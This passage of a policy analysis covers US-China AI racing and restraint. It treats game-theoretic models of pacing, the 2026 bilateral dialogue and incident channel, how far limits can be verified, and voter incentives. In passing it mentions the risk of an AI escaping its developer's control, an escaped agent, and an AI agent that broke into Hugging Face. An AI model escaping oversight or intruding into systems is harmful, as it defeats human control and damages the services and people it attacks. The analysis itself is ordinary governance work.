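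*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models a race between two equal players, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may take part in the real one. If the United States and China agreed to stop publishing powerful weights, a French company could continue to publish its own, and anyone with a copy of an older model could continue to share it. The agreement would still slow the arrival of better open-weight models if most of them came from those two countries.

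Publication can also remove something a leading country could trade for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps its promise because breaking it would mean losing the pact's benefits. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. The follower has less reason to accept if the leader's companies have already published what the leader would have offered.

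### The calls to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted developers to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating pace across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

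The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied a few days later that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat, although Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

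Anthropic promised to act alone only on the step that would barely slow it down. It did not promise to slow its own training while others raced. This could mean that the company believes restraint makes sense only if rivals join in, or that it wanted credit for caution without giving up much. Coordination might also be legally risky, because competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back a product.

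*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a paper prompted by Amodei's call, studies when a firm would slow down for its own benefit. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to go, from a complete pause to full speed. A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has moved beyond a safety threshold, which rises as safety research progresses.

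The paper compares unrestrained development with a pattern it calls pacing. Under pacing, the follower always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance beyond the threshold, then pauses until safety research or the follower catches up. The follower doesn't need to promise anything, because it adds no danger until it catches up.

If the United States leads by as much as Trump claims, it could pause for a while without losing first place. Based on UK AISI's estimate for hacking, the pause might last four to seven months, though that estimate is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. The pause might last longer if Chinese developers depend on distilling new American models, because they would have fewer new outputs to copy.

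The paper's assumption about danger fits the risk of an AI escaping its developer's control better than the risk of misuse. A follower can add danger while it is still behind by publishing its model's weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. A pause by the leader would not prevent that harm, and the leader might want to keep working on defensive tools in the meantime.

Trump rejected a general slowdown. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using the abbreviation for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). If he is right that the winner takes everything, the reward for racing alone is much higher than the 4 in the example, and only a larger shared harm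 would make restraint worthwhile.

Trump did accept voluntary rules for companies. On 29 September, he and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement for companies to police themselves, with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. He called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

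The accord doesn't commit anyone to delay a model's release or slow its training. It could still help with future promises to limit the pace of development, because an auditor inside a company may notice if the company breaks one. But the accord covers only American companies, and the Chinese government has no particular reason to trust auditors those companies choose.

### The American and Chinese dialogue

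The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi then met at the White House. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue, with the next exchange due by November.

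Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that the aims were to avoid misunderstandings between the two countries, share good practice for testing advanced models before release, and keep human judgement in command. Each side would be able to alert the other directly to a serious incident.

These are modest aims, but either country can gain from them even if the other keeps racing. A quick warning about an escaped agent could help both countries contain it. Sharing testing methods also reveals less about a country's position in the race than sharing results, so it avoids much of the danger described in *Racing to the Precipice*. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements didn't say who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

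When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). At the wider summit that day, Trump opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China also takes a different view of the forum for governing AI. In September its foreign ministry said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

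Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that AI makes, and not to let AI launch major military operations by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

Even so, Trump's language had become milder. After the summit he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if the rules destroyed trillions of dollars of value. Such regulations could include tests and incident reports but probably not a limit on training.

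Bessent saw no conflict between the military understanding and competition. He told CNBC that the United States had to stay ahead because its laboratories provided the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that any AI attack "comes from" those models. The claim about attacks is wrong, since the agent that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's models. His argument about defence is better, but it supports giving strong models to defenders, which a country can do without a rapid public release.

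*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, said both sides had confirmed that the exchange due by November would take place on 27 November. No public account of a meeting that day seems to have appeared by the start of December, so it may have been held without publicity, delayed or cancelled.

Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A shared duty would be one of the least burdensome forms of restraint. If only the United States makes its developers wait 30 days, they lose 30 days of their lead, but if both countries impose the wait, the gap between them stays the same and defenders in both gain a month. Developers elsewhere would gain a little ground.

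The dialogue offers China little in return for anything more demanding. A pact like the one in *The IAEA Solution* would require the leading country to share something valuable, but on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to American chips through overseas data centres. Washington does let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chip, but Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chips. If he is right, offering more H200s may not persuade China to accept much restraint.

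### What each side could check

A state that would slow down if its rival did has to know whether the rival has slowed down. How easily it can find out depends on what the two states agree to slow.

| What both states agree to limit | What the other side can observe | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing powerful weights | Anyone can find a published model and test it | Who leaked or renamed a model |
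| Offering powerful models to the public | Foreign testers can open an account and compare models | Versions for the armed forces or selected partners |
| Training stronger models | Large data centres and some purchases of chips | What the chips are doing, and better training methods |
| Letting AI start military operations | Very little | Whether a person really made the decision |

A promise not to publish a model is the easiest kind to check, because a developer can't publish in secret. But by the time a rival discovers a violation, the weights can't be taken back. So the threat of a response has to deter the violation, and the obvious response, publishing a model of one's own, would add to the harm.

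Both governments would also have to agree on which models count as powerful. A good starting point would be the training threshold that appears in both China's draft export controls and the abandoned American rule. But the main evidence that a model fell below the threshold would be its developer's own records, because neither country is likely to let the other's inspectors into its laboratories while each suspects the other of stealing its technology.

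Limits on training are even harder to verify. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one for customers. The evaluators that Amodei wants inside companies could tell the difference. They would help with a treaty only if both sides trusted them, and their reports would reveal how advanced each company was. The inspections that make mutual restraint possible could therefore show two rivals that they are nearly level, which is when *Racing to the Precipice* predicts the most pressure to skimp on safety. Inspectors could reduce this problem by reporting only whether a company had stayed below the limit.

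The military understanding is the weakest on this test. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it or which operations count as major. An officer who approves hundreds of AI recommendations an hour is technically involved in every decision. The understanding may still influence what each army builds, but neither side could safely rely on it in a crisis.

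### Whether voters want speed or caution

Voters can change a government's payoffs even if its rival does nothing. In the example with no shared harm, racing is always better by 1. Suppose voters would punish a government for racing by enough to lower its payoff by 1.5. Racing then brings it 2.5 if the rival slows down and 0.5 if the rival races, while slowing down brings 3 or 1, so it does better by slowing down whatever its rival does. If the rival's leaders face no such punishment, the rival still races and gets 4.

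The American elections of November 2026 are the best recent evidence on what voters might reward. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, by 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

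This suggests that AI had become an important issue, but not that voters wanted to slow it down. The poll's figure combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike because of their noise, land use and effect on electricity bills. A voter could oppose a nearby data centre and still want America to have the world's best models. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections, so the Democrats would probably have made some of their gains anyway.

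Many winning candidates promised action on data centres and digital surveillance, and incoming committee chairs promised to investigate AI companies. These promises are more about oversight than about slowing AI development. A new bipartisan group of House members wants to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership, which avoids choosing between the two.

Some politicians want a slowdown. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked for narrower measures, including mandatory reporting of AI incidents and a government power to stop the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. That power would not restrict training, so it would set the United States back less in a race.

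The new Congress could not easily force either policy on Trump. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. The Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A testing law might win those Republican votes more easily than a pause would.

Trump spoke more warmly about regulation after the election than in September, but he had also just met Xi, and nothing shows whether the election or the meeting mattered more. A better test of public opinion would ask people whether they would accept slower AI development in the US if China didn't slow down, and then whether they would if China did. Their answers could differ greatly, and a government that wanted to negotiate would need to know both.
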